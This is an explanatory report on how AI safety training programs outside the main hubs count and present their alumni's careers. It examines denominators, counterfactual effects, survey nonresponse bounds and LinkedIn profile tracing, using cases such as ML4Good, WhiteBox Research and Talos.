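# Tracking the Careers of Alumni from AI Safety Training Programs outside the Main Hubs

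## The programs, the hubs and what an alumni count is meant to show

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including global catastrophe. Technical researchers try to understand what goes on inside a model (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or train them to pursue the goals their developers intended (alignment). Other people in the field work on policy, governance and advocacy. Since about 2018, organizers in many countries have set up short training programs to bring people into AI safety, and they often tell donors how many of their former participants, or alumni, now work in it. A placement figure is that number or the share of all alumni it represents.

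The field is small enough that such figures matter. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, some 600 of them technical, across every safety organization its author could find. Readers objected that this leaves out people who do safety research in universities without using the label, and that some of the broader institutes included spend only part of their effort on safety. One reader expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting. Even if the true number was twice as large, a program that really added 20 people would have enlarged the field by almost one percent.

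### Where the jobs are

Most of the employers are in two hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research are in Berkeley. London has Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Each hub also has a shared office for the field, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* describes these offices as places where people do research, trade ideas and find mentors. Oxford, Cambridge and Washington have smaller clusters, and so does Brussels because of the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI law.

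*There should be more AI safety hubs* points out that many AI safety jobs require relocation or heavily favor it, and that mid-career people with settled lives can't move as easily as recent graduates can, however convinced they are that the work is important. A nearby program at least lets people in cities such as Warsaw or Manila start without moving.

Organizers outside the hubs also think they can reach people nobody else reaches. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, who ran the AI safety unit of the French nonprofit EffiSciences, argued in 2023 that France and other European countries had a lot of neglected potential, because most of their top students had not yet heard about the most dangerous risks. WhiteBox Research, a small organization in Manila, made a similar case for Southeast Asia in a 2024 funding appeal, saying that the region had about 700 million people and barely any other AI safety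 training programs. Manila itself offered low living costs, English speakers and easy visas.

People who work on the same problem may get more done in the same city, so an initiative that keeps them away from the Bay Area or London could do net harm even while it helps those who can't move. *There should be more AI safety hubs* lists this objection to its own proposal. Training people locally also doesn't create local jobs. Dana and colleagues found that many of the students they had trained could not find a first internship or research program, and called the existing pipelines "clogged".

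### Types of program

Reading groups are the least demanding type of program. The one AIS Collab Germany ran in 2023 and 2024 put beginners into weekly discussion groups, mostly online, for about two months, with two to three hours of work a week. It accepted almost everyone who applied, including 82 of 83 applicants in summer 2024. By 2025 it had spread far beyond Germany, with 32 of its 234 participants in London and only 12 in Berlin. So a program from outside the hubs can have a fair number of alumni who already lived in a hub when they joined.

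ML4Good, which grew out of EffiSciences, began with ten-day bootcamps in the French countryside. Students went from the basics of PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, to building a transformer (the design behind today's language models) from scratch. Dana and colleagues came to believe that the camps helped mostly by launching people into the field, and less by teaching them machine learning. The camps ML4Good (2026) now advertises last eight days and are free apart from travel. Each takes about 20 people from the surrounding region, and there are technical and governance versions. Carolina Oliveira, then one of the organization's two full-time staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that 130 to 150 people apply for a typical camp and about 40 reach the interview stage. Interviewers cared most about applicants' motivation and plans, and second about their technical background.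 The average camp cost about €30,000, or roughly €1,500 per participant.

Research fellowships last longer and expect participants to produce something. WhiteBox chose the 13 fellows in its first cohort from 53 applicants, and their average age was 21. They worked 10 to 15 hours a week for about five months, mostly in eight-hour Saturday sessions. The first phase was training in interpretability. Fellows who completed it spent three months on their own research problem, most with an outside mentor.

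In a fellowship with paid placements, the program arranges a first job. The Talos Fellowship, aimed at EU policy, starts with eight weeks of training and a seven-day summit in Brussels. Fellows can then spend four to six months at a think tank or another AI policy organization. Each extra placement costs about $18,000, according to Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*.

AI Safety Camp, the oldest of the five programs, is an online research camp with no fixed curriculum. Holton and Yagudin, whom its organizers commissioned to assess it, describe a kind of matching service in which people interested in AI safety join a research mentor, work as a project team for some weeks, and write up what they find.

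These programs often lead into one another. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as an online course from BlueDot, a large London-based provider. It lists MATS, a research training fellowship based in the hubs, among the places its alumni have gone. WhiteBox aimed to get its fellows into further fellowships, roles or grants. A feeder program is one whose alumni typically do more training before they take a job. A low placement figure soon after such a program ends may be a poor measure of how well it works.

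### Why funders ask for a placement figure

Donors fund these programs to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI, but nobody can observe that risk directly. If no catastrophe happens, there will be no way to tell which programs helped prevent it. The programs are meant to work through a chain of steps: a program trains a person, the person gets a job, they produce research or policy in that job, and the research or policy lowers the risk. Funders use careers as a proxy for safety because getting a job is about the last step that an outsider can check within a year or two, often on LinkedIn.

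Alumni counts are an imperfect proxy for a program's effect on safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits how 17 such programs evaluate themselves. In the discussion under it, Ryan Kidd of MATS warned that near-term proxies might be highly misleading, and gave the example of RLHF, the method of training a model on human ratings of its answers. Safety researchers still disagree about whether RLHF made the world safer or more dangerous, but someone who spent three years improving it would count as a successful placement either way.

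Still, these numbers influence a lot of funding. Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on AI safety talent programs. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), bases its argument for such grants partly on a multiplier effect, in which a person who brings several others into the field can get more done than by doing the research alone. The rest of the argument comes from conversations with people who work on AI risk and from larger surveys, which suggest that past programs had large effects on those now in the field. Surveys of people who made it into the field can show what helped them, but they leave out everyone who took the same course and went on to do something else. A count based on a program's full list of alumni includes those people.

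The funder Coefficient Giving reviewed a round of grants to career programs, most of them not about AI, and estimated about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar. It called the numbers early and uncertain. It also said that applicants tracked their outcomes in very different ways, and it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

Programs, for their part, present their alumni's careers as evidence of their results. In an appeal for Talos, Conrad mentions alumni in the EU AI Office and in senior posts at Brussels think tanks, and says that many placements turn into full-time roles for people who otherwise might not have entered the field. A reader could verify the alumni's jobs from public profiles, but the profiles can't show whether those people would have entered the field without Talos.

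### From a count to people added

When a program announces that some number of its alumni "now work in AI safety", most readers will take this to mean that the field has that many more people in it. Thomas-Walters sets out what would have to be true for that. A placement makes the field bigger only if the alumnus would not have got there without the program, and if nobody equally good would have filled the job. Both conditions fit into one line:

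**people added = N × (p1 − p0) × (1 − r)**

N is the number of alumni, and p1 is the share of them in safety work at some date after the program. p0, the baseline entry rate, is the share of the same people who would have been in safety work at that date if they had never attended. The difference, p1 − p0, is the program's effect on its own participants. r accounts for replacement and is the share of alumni brought into safety work by the program whose jobs an equally good person would otherwise have taken.

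Suppose two programs have 50 alumni each, and 20 from each, or 40 percent, now work in AI safety. The first recruited people who were new to the subject, 10 percent of whom would have entered the field anyway (p0). The second picked applicants who were already on their way into the field, so its p0 is 30 percent. If r is 20 percent for both, the first program has added 50 × (0.4 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 12 people and the second 50 × (0.4 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 4. Both can truthfully publish the same figure, N × p1 = 20, because it leaves out p0 and r.

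EffiSciences once published both sorts of number separately for the same events. After the first two French ML4Good camps, Dana and colleagues counted 16 of 36 participants as highly involved in the field, and estimated that the camps were responsible for 7.4 full-time equivalents. The gap isn't a clean measure of p0, because the first number is a count of people, including some who were still studying, while the second is an amount of working time. The second number was also the organizers' own guess.

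p0 is probably well above zero in selective programs. ML4Good's interviewers look for people who are driven to work in AI safety, which is a sensible way to fill 20 places with people who will use the training. These people are also the most likely to have entered the field without the program, but nobody yet knows what share of them would have. Clay gathered more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* and named this share as part of the "Golden Egg" still to be found. None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison with people who didn't attend.

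There is even less evidence on r, because it has to come from employers. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that organizations hire very selectively because they lack senior people to supervise juniors. This could mean that r is high, if many good juniors are competing for a few supervised posts, or low, if employers would rather leave a post empty than take their second choice.

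The formula also gives every person equal weight, which few organizers think is right. Someone who had worked with ML4Good commented on the audit that a camp runs mainly for its three best participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. If that is right, two programs that each add four people may differ greatly in impact.

### Added, sooner, or in the region

Not every program claims to have added people to the field. To support that claim, a program needs an estimate of p0, ideally from similar people who did not attend, and some idea of r from those who do the hiring.

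Kidd wrote that MATS's chief goal is to get talent into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the sole cause of every hire. In Kidd's view, perhaps only a few years are left before AI matches human abilities across the board, so an earlier start is worth paying for. If ten alumni each start nine months sooner than they otherwise would have, the field gains seven and a half years of work, even though it ends up with no more people. The formula captures this gain poorly, because p1 − p0 may be large six months after the program but fall to nothing by three years, when the same people would have arrived by themselves. To measure the gain, a program needs to know how long its alumni took to reach a first safety job and how long comparable people took without it. Thomas-Walters replied to Kidd that time to first role is easy enough to observe, and might even make the comparison simpler.

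Other programs aim to build up AI safety work in their own region. WhiteBox's long-term goal is a thriving AI safety community in Southeast Asia, and EffiSciences wanted safety research to take root in French universities. The evidence for this kind of success is mostly local, and much of it isn't about jobs. A placement figure would miss nearly all of the evidence from EffiSciences, which could point to an accredited course at three top universities, with two former students due to teach it the following year, and to a weekly meeting in Paris that had grown from a couple of people to about 15. Its first bootcamp also led to a group in Lausanne, which organized another bootcamp in Switzerland.

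An alumni count can even rise when the local community loses a researcher. WhiteBox's targets for 2024 included placing at least one fellow in a program such as MATS that the fellow would not otherwise have got into. A fellow who got in this way and then stayed in Berkeley would meet the target and add one to any count of alumni in AI safety. But the community in Manila would have lost one of its few trained researchers, at least until that person came back or began to mentor the next cohort from abroad.

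## Deciding who is an alumnus and what counts as a safety job

In the formula for people added, the headcount N and the share p1 both depend on what organizers decide before they trace anyone: whom to call an alumnus, which activities to accept as work in AI safety, and on what date to count. These decisions can double or triple a published percentage even if nobody's career changes.

### Applicants, participants and completers

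The choice of denominator matters most for free online courses, because so many people drop out. AIS Collab Germany had 118 applicants for its winter 2023 course and confirmed more than 95 percent of them, but only 63 came to at least one session. Weekly attendance fell from about 90 percent at the start to about 40 percent by week eight, and 30 people completed the course. The following summer, 83 people applied, 60 came at least once and 38 finished.

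Suppose six people from each course later found a job in AI safety. That figure is invented, but the other numbers in the table come from the organizers.

| Denominator | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 6 of 118 (5%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Everyone who came at least once | 6 of 63 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Everyone who completed | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |

The same six jobs give the winter course a placement rate of 5 percent if the organizers divide by applicants and 20 percent if they divide by completers. The summer course has the higher rate per applicant but the lower rate per completer, because a smaller share of the winter applicants finished.

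Applicants are a poor denominator for any program that turns people away. WhiteBox Research admitted 13 of 53 applicants and never trained the other 40, so a funder can't learn much about the training's effects from their careers, though they may be useful as a comparison group. Even in an open course, the teaching has little to do with the careers of people who signed up but never came.

Dividing by the number of completers has a worse problem, since finishing a course is partly a sign of motivation. People who drop out are probably less likely to end up in the field, so leaving them out makes the course look more effective than it was for everyone who started it. Organizers also decide what counts as completion. AIS Collab Germany recommended mandatory exercises and stricter requirements for certificates, which may well improve the course. But if a stricter standard cut the number of completers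 from 30 to 20 and the same six people got jobs, the rate among completers would rise from 20 to 30 percent.

For most purposes the best denominator is everyone who started. Medical researchers follow a similar rule when their trial results include patients who stopped taking the drug. The rule only works if "started" means the same thing every year. In 2023 and 2024, AIS Collab Germany counted people as active if they came to at least one session. In 2025 it counted the 236 people it had assigned to discussion groups, out of 312 accepted, and reported that the active share of accepted people had improved from 73 to 76 percent. Someone who was assigned to a group but never came would count as active in 2025 but not in 2024, so the improvement may not be real.

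Some programs could report on an even narrower group. The Talos Fellowship gives paid placements to what it calls its top fellows, and it could truthfully publish the share of placed fellows who went on to a permanent job. That figure would help a think tank decide whether to host a fellow, but it would be misleading for the fellowship as a whole because Talos had already picked the strongest people.

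A program's own staff can also end up in the count. Dana and colleagues reported 43 "highly engaged" people across all of EffiSciences' AI safety activities, and the table behind that total includes a row for the unit's founders and volunteers. WhiteBox was more careful, excluding its founders from the target of three capable researchers in its first funding proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*. Alumni who return to teach the next cohort are harder to classify. They do work in the field, but a program can raise its placement rate by hiring its own graduates even if no other employer wants them.

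In small cohorts, one person's luck may affect the placement rate more than the choice of denominator does. WhiteBox had 13 fellows, so a single job offer changes its rate by almost eight percentage points. Ten of the 13 went on to the research phase, and if only those ten are counted, the same offer changes the rate by ten points. A program of this size should publish the counts along with any percentage.

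### Full-time jobs, further training and intentions

Organizers have even more choice about whom to count in the numerator. In a hypothetical cohort of 20 people who finished a bootcamp a year ago, four have full-time jobs at safety organizations, and two are on six-month placements that the program pays for. Three have gone on to another fellowship, one has a grant for independent research, and two have started PhDs on safety topics. Four work on a safety project in their spare time, three say they intend to enter the field, and one has lost interest. An organizer who counts only full-time jobs would report 20 percent. Adding the placements, fellowships, grant and PhDs raises the figure to 60 percent. It rises to 80 percent if side projects also count, and to 95 percent if the people who intend to enter the field are included.

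A full-time job is the best evidence on this list, because an employer outside the program assessed the person and decided to pay them. But the employer's name often isn't enough to tell whether the job is a safety job. Google DeepMind, for example, employs safety researchers and also many people who make its models more capable. WhiteBox wrote in its first proposal that it would not support anyone who wanted a non-safety role at a top AI lab, so it presumably would not want to count such a job in its results. Outsiders have the same difficulty classifying jobs. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* used AI tools to extract the data and human judgment to decide which alumni worked in AI safety. It calls that judgment subjective and the results "directional".

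Further fellowships and grants also involve a decision by someone outside the program. They often end within months, though, and the person may then leave the field. They are still the natural outcome for a feeder program to count. A PhD lasts for years and is a normal way into research for the French students EffiSciences taught. Whether to count it depends on its topic, which can change after the first year.

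Independent research without a grant is harder to judge, because nobody has selected the person or is paying for their time. A tracker could count only people who have published something others can read. For side projects, recording hours is more informative than recording only whether someone has a project. WhiteBox separated part-time effort from jobs and fellowships by setting a goal of having at least four fellows spend ten or more hours a week on safety training or interpretability projects by the end of 2024.

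Stated intentions are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. About a quarter of AIS Collab Germany's participants said at the end of the course that they were interested in a career in AI safety. That is useful to know about a beginners' course, but it doesn't show what participants did afterwards.

### Two broad definitions

EffiSciences counted 16 of 36 ML4Good participants (44 percent) as "highly involved". Dana and colleagues didn't define that phrase, but they explained the nearly identical "highly engaged" as covering people who are convinced of the problem and working on it in some way, for instance by studying, writing blog posts, helping to teach courses, doing internships, attending MATS or working on policy. Under that description, a student who writes blog posts counts the same as someone with a policy job.

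The organizers dealt with part of this problem by counting working time as well as people. The 43 highly engaged people added up to 23 full-time equivalents, or a little over half a working week each on average. Full-time equivalents are a better measure than a headcount for a group with so many students. The figure of 23 was partly a forecast, though, because the organizers were estimating how much these people would work on AI safety "in the coming months".

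Elsewhere in the same post, Dana and colleagues reported that EffiSciences had reached 700 students, 30 of whom were already orienting their careers toward safety research or field-building. That is about 4 percent, a tenth of the bootcamp figure. Both figures can be right, because the 700 include people who attended a single talk, while the 36 bootcamp participants spent ten days at a lodge studying machine learning.

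WhiteBox put dates and probabilities on its definition of success, which few programs do. In mid-2024 its three staff members averaged their forecasts. They gave a 75 percent chance that at least one fellow would be "counterfactually accepted" by the end of the year into an AI safety research fellowship, role or grant that took up at least half of the fellow's working time. If that happened, they gave a 65 percent chance that at least two more would follow by May 2025. The chance of meeting both goals was therefore 0.75 × 0.65, or about 49 percent.

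WhiteBox loosened its definition of success between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wanted three people who could do serious interpretability research, and gave a MATS fellowship as an example of what would qualify. By spring 2024 the goal was one fellow in a full-time research fellowship. A few months later half-time was enough, and roles and grants counted too. WhiteBox explained that a place in a program like MATS might be hard to get, which was realistic for a first cohort aged 18 to 26. But the looser definition also made success depend on how fellows divided their time. The forecast for 2024 rose from 52 to 75 percent after Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and a research fellowship, invited five of the fellows to join that fellowship. WhiteBox thought at least one of them would spend half their time on it. If all five had spent two days a week on it, none would have counted.

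"Counterfactually accepted" also combines the claim that a fellow got into Apart's program with the claim that they wouldn't have got in without WhiteBox. Anyone can check the first, but the second is a judgment about p0, and the people who ran the training would be the ones making it. It would be clearer to publish the number of acceptances and then, separately, how many of them WhiteBox thinks it caused.

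The public record of WhiteBox's grants doesn't show how the forecasts turned out. Tan, a WhiteBox co-founder, gave no result for either forecast in the final reports on two of the grants and referred readers to a separate retrospective. The forecasts would be hard to score anyway, because the staff made them conditional on full funding for the second cohort, and the $93,200 that WhiteBox then got from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, covered only the smaller of its two budgets. The 75 and 65 percent figures are how confident the staff were beforehand, not placement rates, so they aren't comparable with the 44 percent from ML4Good. One cohort of 13 in Manila also can't represent programs in India, Singapore, Japan or South Korea.

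### Placements the program pays for

Talos Network, which runs the Talos Fellowship, published a higher figure than EffiSciences did. In an appeal for donations toward its 2026 budget, it reported that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70 percent, had moved into roles contributing directly to "advanced AI policy and safety". Later in the appeal, Talos describes the roles as contributing to "AI safety", without mentioning policy. A full-time job in Brussels on AI and competition law could fit the first description but not the second. The Open Markets Institute, which is best known for its work against monopolies, hosts Talos fellows.

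A bigger uncertainty is that Talos doesn't say whether the 58 include people on placements it pays for. The appeal lists the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, both as a place where alumni now work and as one where a €20,000 donation would fund a fellow for six months. Another host, the Centre for Future Generations, confirmed in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that Talos funds the placements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, announced a $129,000 grant for the fellowship in *Talos Network* (2026) and described the program as offering fellows employment. A fellow on one of these placements could truthfully say in a survey that they have a job in AI policy.

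The answer could change the figure a lot. Conrad mentioned 17 existing think-tank placements in an earlier appeal. If 17 of the 58 were on a paid placement when Talos counted, and had no other job in the field, the figure without them would be 41 of 83, or 49 percent. If Talos had already left such people out, the figure would stay at 70 percent.

Fellows on paid placements can reasonably be counted as having safety jobs, because they do real policy research and often write papers, and Talos has found that a placement makes a fellow much more likely to get a good job afterward. But if they are counted, every €20,000 donated can add one person to the number of alumni in safety jobs for half a year, even if no employer would have hired that person. Donors who want to know whether the training leads to jobs need paid placements and other jobs reported separately.

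Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, also advertises a figure of about 70 percent. In *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, this is the share of recent fellows who continued on fully funded extensions of up to six months. Pivotal is clear that it is counting extensions, which are not permanent jobs, but someone who saw only the two percentages in a list might think the programs were equally successful at finding people jobs.

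The 83 in the denominator needs explaining too, because Talos describes an active alumni network of more than 100 professionals. The extra people may be fellows from the latest intake who had not had time to find a job, and leaving them out would be sensible, but Talos doesn't say who they are. If the network had exactly 100 members and all of them belonged in the count, the 58 would make up 58 percent of the total.

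Talos's older plans were also more modest than its later results. Conrad's appeal set a goal for 2030 of more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers, or about half of graduates. The fellowship may have done better than its staff expected. A "role" may also be easier to get than a "career", especially if a role can last only six months.

Talos cites a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, as independent validation of its success. According to Talos, the survey of AI safety organizations' hiring needs ranked it second in the world as a source of policy talent. This is good outside evidence that employers think well of its fellows. But it doesn't confirm Talos's count of 58 placements, since employers could rank it that highly whether it had placed 40 people or 60.

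### Three months or two years

A count three months after a program ends mostly shows whether people took a next step. AIS Collab Germany recommended a survey at that point, which makes sense for a beginners' course. By then, participants might have applied to a bootcamp or joined a local group, but few will have found a job. Dana and colleagues, who organized a bootcamp, wanted their students to understand that they could start doing meaningful work within two years, so a three-month job count would come much too early for many of them. An undergraduate in Manila who returns to finish a degree after WhiteBox's fellowship may be doing what the organizers hoped for.

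A count taken 24 months after the program can show whether alumni found work in the field and stayed. It is less useful for deciding whether to fund the next cohort, because the program may have changed its curriculum and staff since then. Other things, including other training programs, will also have had more time to affect the alumni's careers.

Organizers also have to choose between counting alumni who have ever held a safety job and counting those who hold one when the count is made. Talos's wording, that alumni "transitioned" into roles between 2022 and 2025, fits the first reading better. For a given cohort, the first figure can never fall, because it still includes someone who spent six months at a think tank in 2023 and now works for a bank. A count of current jobholders would leave that person out, and it is the figure most readers will have in mind when they see that alumni "now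 work in AI safety".

Many programs pool all their cohorts, which mixes people who have had three years to find a job with people who have had three months. Suppose 24 of the 30 people in a program's first cohort are in safety jobs after two years, and 10 of the 50 people in its new cohort are in safety jobs after three months. The pooled figure is 34 of 80, or 43 percent, although the rate is 80 percent for the first cohort and 20 percent for the new one. If the program stopped recruiting, the pooled figure would probably rise over the next year as the newer alumni found work.

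Counting each cohort at the same length of time after its program ends avoids this. It would also settle most of the doubt about Talos, whose placements for junior fellows last at most six months. If the count were taken a year after the placements begin, those fellows would be either in a job that someone else pays for or out of the field.

A deadline set as a calendar date can fall before the training ends if a program runs late, as happened with WhiteBox's second cohort. WhiteBox planned to run the cohort from about October 2024 to March 2025, which would have left fellows two months to find a position before the May 2025 deadline. But according to EA Philippines' *May 2025 Newsletter* (2025), from the country's effective altruism group, the fellows were to present their research projects on June 1 and 2. Any fellows who counted toward the goal would therefore have had to find a position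 before finishing the training meant to help them get it. A deadline of six months after the final session would have shifted with the program's schedule.

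## Finding out where alumni are now

Once organizers have decided whom to count and on what date, they can survey those people or look them up on LinkedIn, personal sites and lists of publications, a method called profile tracing. Alumni know best how they spend their time and who pays them, but many never answer surveys. Tracing doesn't depend on a reply, but whoever does it can misread a job title or find nothing. Both methods miss people, probably most often those who have left AI safety.

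### Getting alumni to answer

Response rates vary widely. EY's *UWaterloo Alumni Impact Report* (2026) draws on a survey of graduates of the University of Waterloo in Canada. Of the people invited, 4.6 percent replied, which EY calls comparable to the average for such surveys. Generation, a nonprofit that trains people for jobs, had a response rate of 27 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024, when the rates in India and Kenya were close to 60 percent. Its latest survey got 48 percent across 15 countries. So an organization may be able to raise a low response rate.

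The response rate also leaves out alumni who were never invited. EY invited the 115,023 Waterloo graduates who had a registered email address, out of 255,034 graduates in all, so the roughly 5,300 replies represent only 2 percent of all graduates. A small program can lose people the same way when students graduate and their university email accounts close. The easiest fix is to ask for a personal email address and a LinkedIn link on the application form, when people still have a reason to provide them.

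When people apply to ML4Good, they also agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation before the bootcamp and to fill in surveys after it. They don't sign a formal document because, as Oliveira told Gaspar, that would only make more work for the staff. This promise takes little effort to get and probably helps with the first survey, but it may not do much to get a reply two years later from someone who now works in another field and no longer reads the newsletter.

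Reminders help more if organizers know who hasn't replied. AIS Collab Germany used anonymous surveys, which may have made people more candid about the teaching. But anonymity prevents organizers from sending reminders only to people who haven't replied, or looking those people up on LinkedIn. Organizers can solve both problems and keep most of the privacy by giving each participant a code and having one staff member hold the list that links codes to names. If they also record the date of each reply, they can see whether people who answered only after the third reminder are less likely to work in AI safety than people who answered on the first day. If so, people who never answered are probably even less likely to work in the field.

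AIS Collab Germany's survey also came at the end of the course, when fewer than half of the active participants were still attending, so it probably reached few dropouts. The organizers of ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer course, also surveyed students at the end, and nearly all graduates said they were interested in learning about the subject. The organizers wrote that the real test would be a later survey of what the students were doing.

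A survey some months after a program can show that participants did more than organizers expected. The organizers of an AI safety retreat asked participants about its effects four months afterward, and 36 people answered, about 54 percent. At the end of the retreat, nine people had said they wanted to start a project because of it, and one organizer guessed that perhaps five would follow through. By the time of the survey, more than nine had started one. Five people had applied to MATS as a result of the retreat, and one had quit a job to move into AI safety. People with something to report may have been more likely to reply, but that would not explain the projects themselves.

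The retreat's organizers asked a single free-text question about its impact and sorted the answers into their own categories. They left out projects that people said they would have started anyway. A free-text question lets people mention effects nobody thought to ask about, but someone who has a new job may not mention it. One organizer also suspected that people remember concrete results more easily than vague ones, such as feeling part of a community.

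For a placement figure, it's better to ask alumni for plain facts: employer, job title, start date, hours per week on AI safety, and who pays the salary. Organizers can then apply their own definition of a safety job, and change it later without writing to everyone again. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49 percent of respondents were "working/interning" on AI alignment or control, but because this was a single category, readers can't tell how many had a permanent job. After a 2024 extension of its fellowship, MATS followed up by both survey and interview, and reported separately that 61 percent of scholars were working full-time on AI safety and 22 percent were doing some safety-related work.

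Small changes in wording can also spoil a comparison between years. In winter 2023, about half of AIS Collab Germany's respondents said they wouldn't have engaged with AI safety "content or programs" without the course. In summer 2024, according to the organizers' summary, 25 percent wouldn't have participated in AI safety "initiatives". Someone who would have read a few articles anyway might answer those two questions differently. Only eight people responded in the summer, so two more people giving that answer would have raised the figure to 50 percent.

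### Best-case and worst-case bounds

AIS Collab Germany reported those results as shares of its participants, although the answers came from about 18 of 63 people in the winter and 8 of 60 in the summer. The organizers called the results indicative rather than definitive, and published the response rates, so readers can work out how far off the figures could be.

The calculation takes only a minute. Suppose a program has N alumni, n of them answered, and a of those said yes. In the worst case, everyone who didn't answer would have said no. In the best case, they would all have said yes:

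**lowest possible share = a ÷ N**

**highest possible share = (a + N − n) ÷ N**

In winter 2023, 18 of the 63 participants answered, and half of them said yes. The share among all 63 could be anywhere from 14 percent (9 of 63), if the other 45 would all have said no, to 86 percent (54 of 63), if they would all have said yes. The published 50 percent is therefore compatible with a course that introduced nearly everyone to the subject and with one whose participants would mostly have found it anyway.

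In the 2024 MATS survey, 72 alumni (46 percent) responded, and 78 percent of them were working on alignment, including those working independently. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) counted four of 24 survey respondents as people the camp had turned into AI safety researchers.

| Survey | Answered | Published share of respondents | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
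|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023: would not otherwise have engaged | 18 of 63 | 50% | 14% | 86% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024: would not otherwise have taken part | 8 of 60 | 25% | 3% | 90% |
| MATS, 2024: working on alignment | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Arb Research, AI Safety Camp: became researchers | 24 of 249 | 17% | 2% | 92% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible share equals the share of alumni who didn't answer. With a response rate of 50 percent, the gap is 50 points, whatever the respondents said. To narrow it to 20 points, a program needs answers from 80 percent of its alumni, and none of these surveys came close to that.

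Arb Research itself published the worst-case figure for AI Safety Camp, 1.6 percent. Arb's directors deserve credit for printing such an unflattering number, since they had attended the camp and had friends in the community. They also tracked participants by other means and concluded that 5 to 10 percent plausibly became AI safety researchers, well below the 17 percent among survey respondents.

The extremes are very unlikely, because they require that either all or none of the 85 or so MATS alumni who didn't answer the survey were still in the field. It is reasonable to assume that people who don't answer are no more likely to work in AI safety than people who do. The highest plausible share is then the share among respondents, so the range for MATS becomes 36 to 78 percent. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a later MATS survey with 123 respondents, gives this assumption some support,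 as it describes its respondents as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

The assumption is less safe for AIS Collab Germany's question. Someone who dropped out after one session might never have heard of AI safety otherwise. That person would have answered yes, though the course may have made little difference to their life.

EY weighted its Waterloo responses to better represent all the alumni in the study. Weighting can correct for things a university has on record, such as age or degree. If engineers answer half as often as historians, for example, each engineer's answer counts twice as much as a historian's. But people who answer an AI safety survey probably differ from those who don't mainly in enthusiasm, and weighting can't correct for that unless somebody measured it beforehand.

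Finding out about some of the non-respondents is more useful than any assumption about them. For example, a bootcamp might have 50 alumni, of whom 20 answer its survey and 12 say they have safety jobs. That is 60 percent of respondents, but the share of all alumni could be anywhere from 24 to 84 percent. The organizers then pick 10 of the 30 non-respondents at random and phone them until they reach all ten. If two of the ten have safety jobs, then probably about six of the 30 do, which brings the estimate for the whole camp to 18 of 50, or 36 percent. This is much better than assuming the 30 non-respondents are like the 20 respondents, though it's still rough, because another ten names might have included one safety job or four.

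ML4Good has made a similar adjustment. In 2026, after Thomas-Walters's audit found that only two of 17 programs gave a response rate, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only for a funding application. Jack S, commenting for ML4Good under the audit, wrote that the assessment includes the response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who didn't respond, a full cost per outcome, and a list of caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it sent the alumni survey, though not before the bootcamps took place. Choosing them before the survey keeps an organization from picking whichever definition makes the answers look best. ML4Good had no comparison with rejected applicants but aimed to add one for its next cohort.

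The accuracy of an extrapolation depends on what the program assumes about non-respondents. If it applies the respondents' rate to everyone else, the percentage stays the same and only the headcount grows. Readers need to know what rate the program used for non-respondents and where that rate came from.

### Looking alumni up

Clay has the largest collection of AI safety fellows' public profiles, with 647 from nine fellowships. Clay picked programs that could lead directly to a job, including MATS, Talos, Pivotal and the fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The profiles cover current participants as well as alumni. Clay judged that about 80 percent of the alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits.

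The dataset includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay estimated that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. We can calculate bounds as we would for a survey, treating the alumni Clay didn't find as people who didn't respond. If Clay found half of the alumni, and 80 percent of those work in AI safety, then between 40 and 90 percent of all alumni do. If Clay found only a third, the range is 27 to 93 percent. Even these ranges assume that Clay classified everyone correctly. The 80 percent figure is also weak evidence about bootcamps or reading groups, whose alumni are usually much further from a job.

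A reader of Clay's post noticed that MATS claimed 446 alumni while Clay had found 218. The reader thought some of the missing alumni might have left AI safety and no longer considered MATS worth listing on their profiles, while others might be senior people in the field who had removed it to get fewer messages from strangers. The reader expected the first group to account for more of the gap, which seems right. Alumni applying for safety jobs have a good reason to list a well-known safety fellowship. The name means little to a bank or a games company, so alumni who work at one might leave the three-month fellowship off their profiles.

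If that's what happened, the share of safety workers is higher among the people Clay found than among all alumni. Coverage also seems to vary between programs. Clay found about half of the alumni MATS claims, but it found 62 people from Talos, about three quarters of the 83 alumni Talos counted from 2022 to 2025, though the dates may not match exactly. A ranking of fellowships by the share of traced alumni in safety jobs could therefore partly reflect how often people list each fellowship on LinkedIn.

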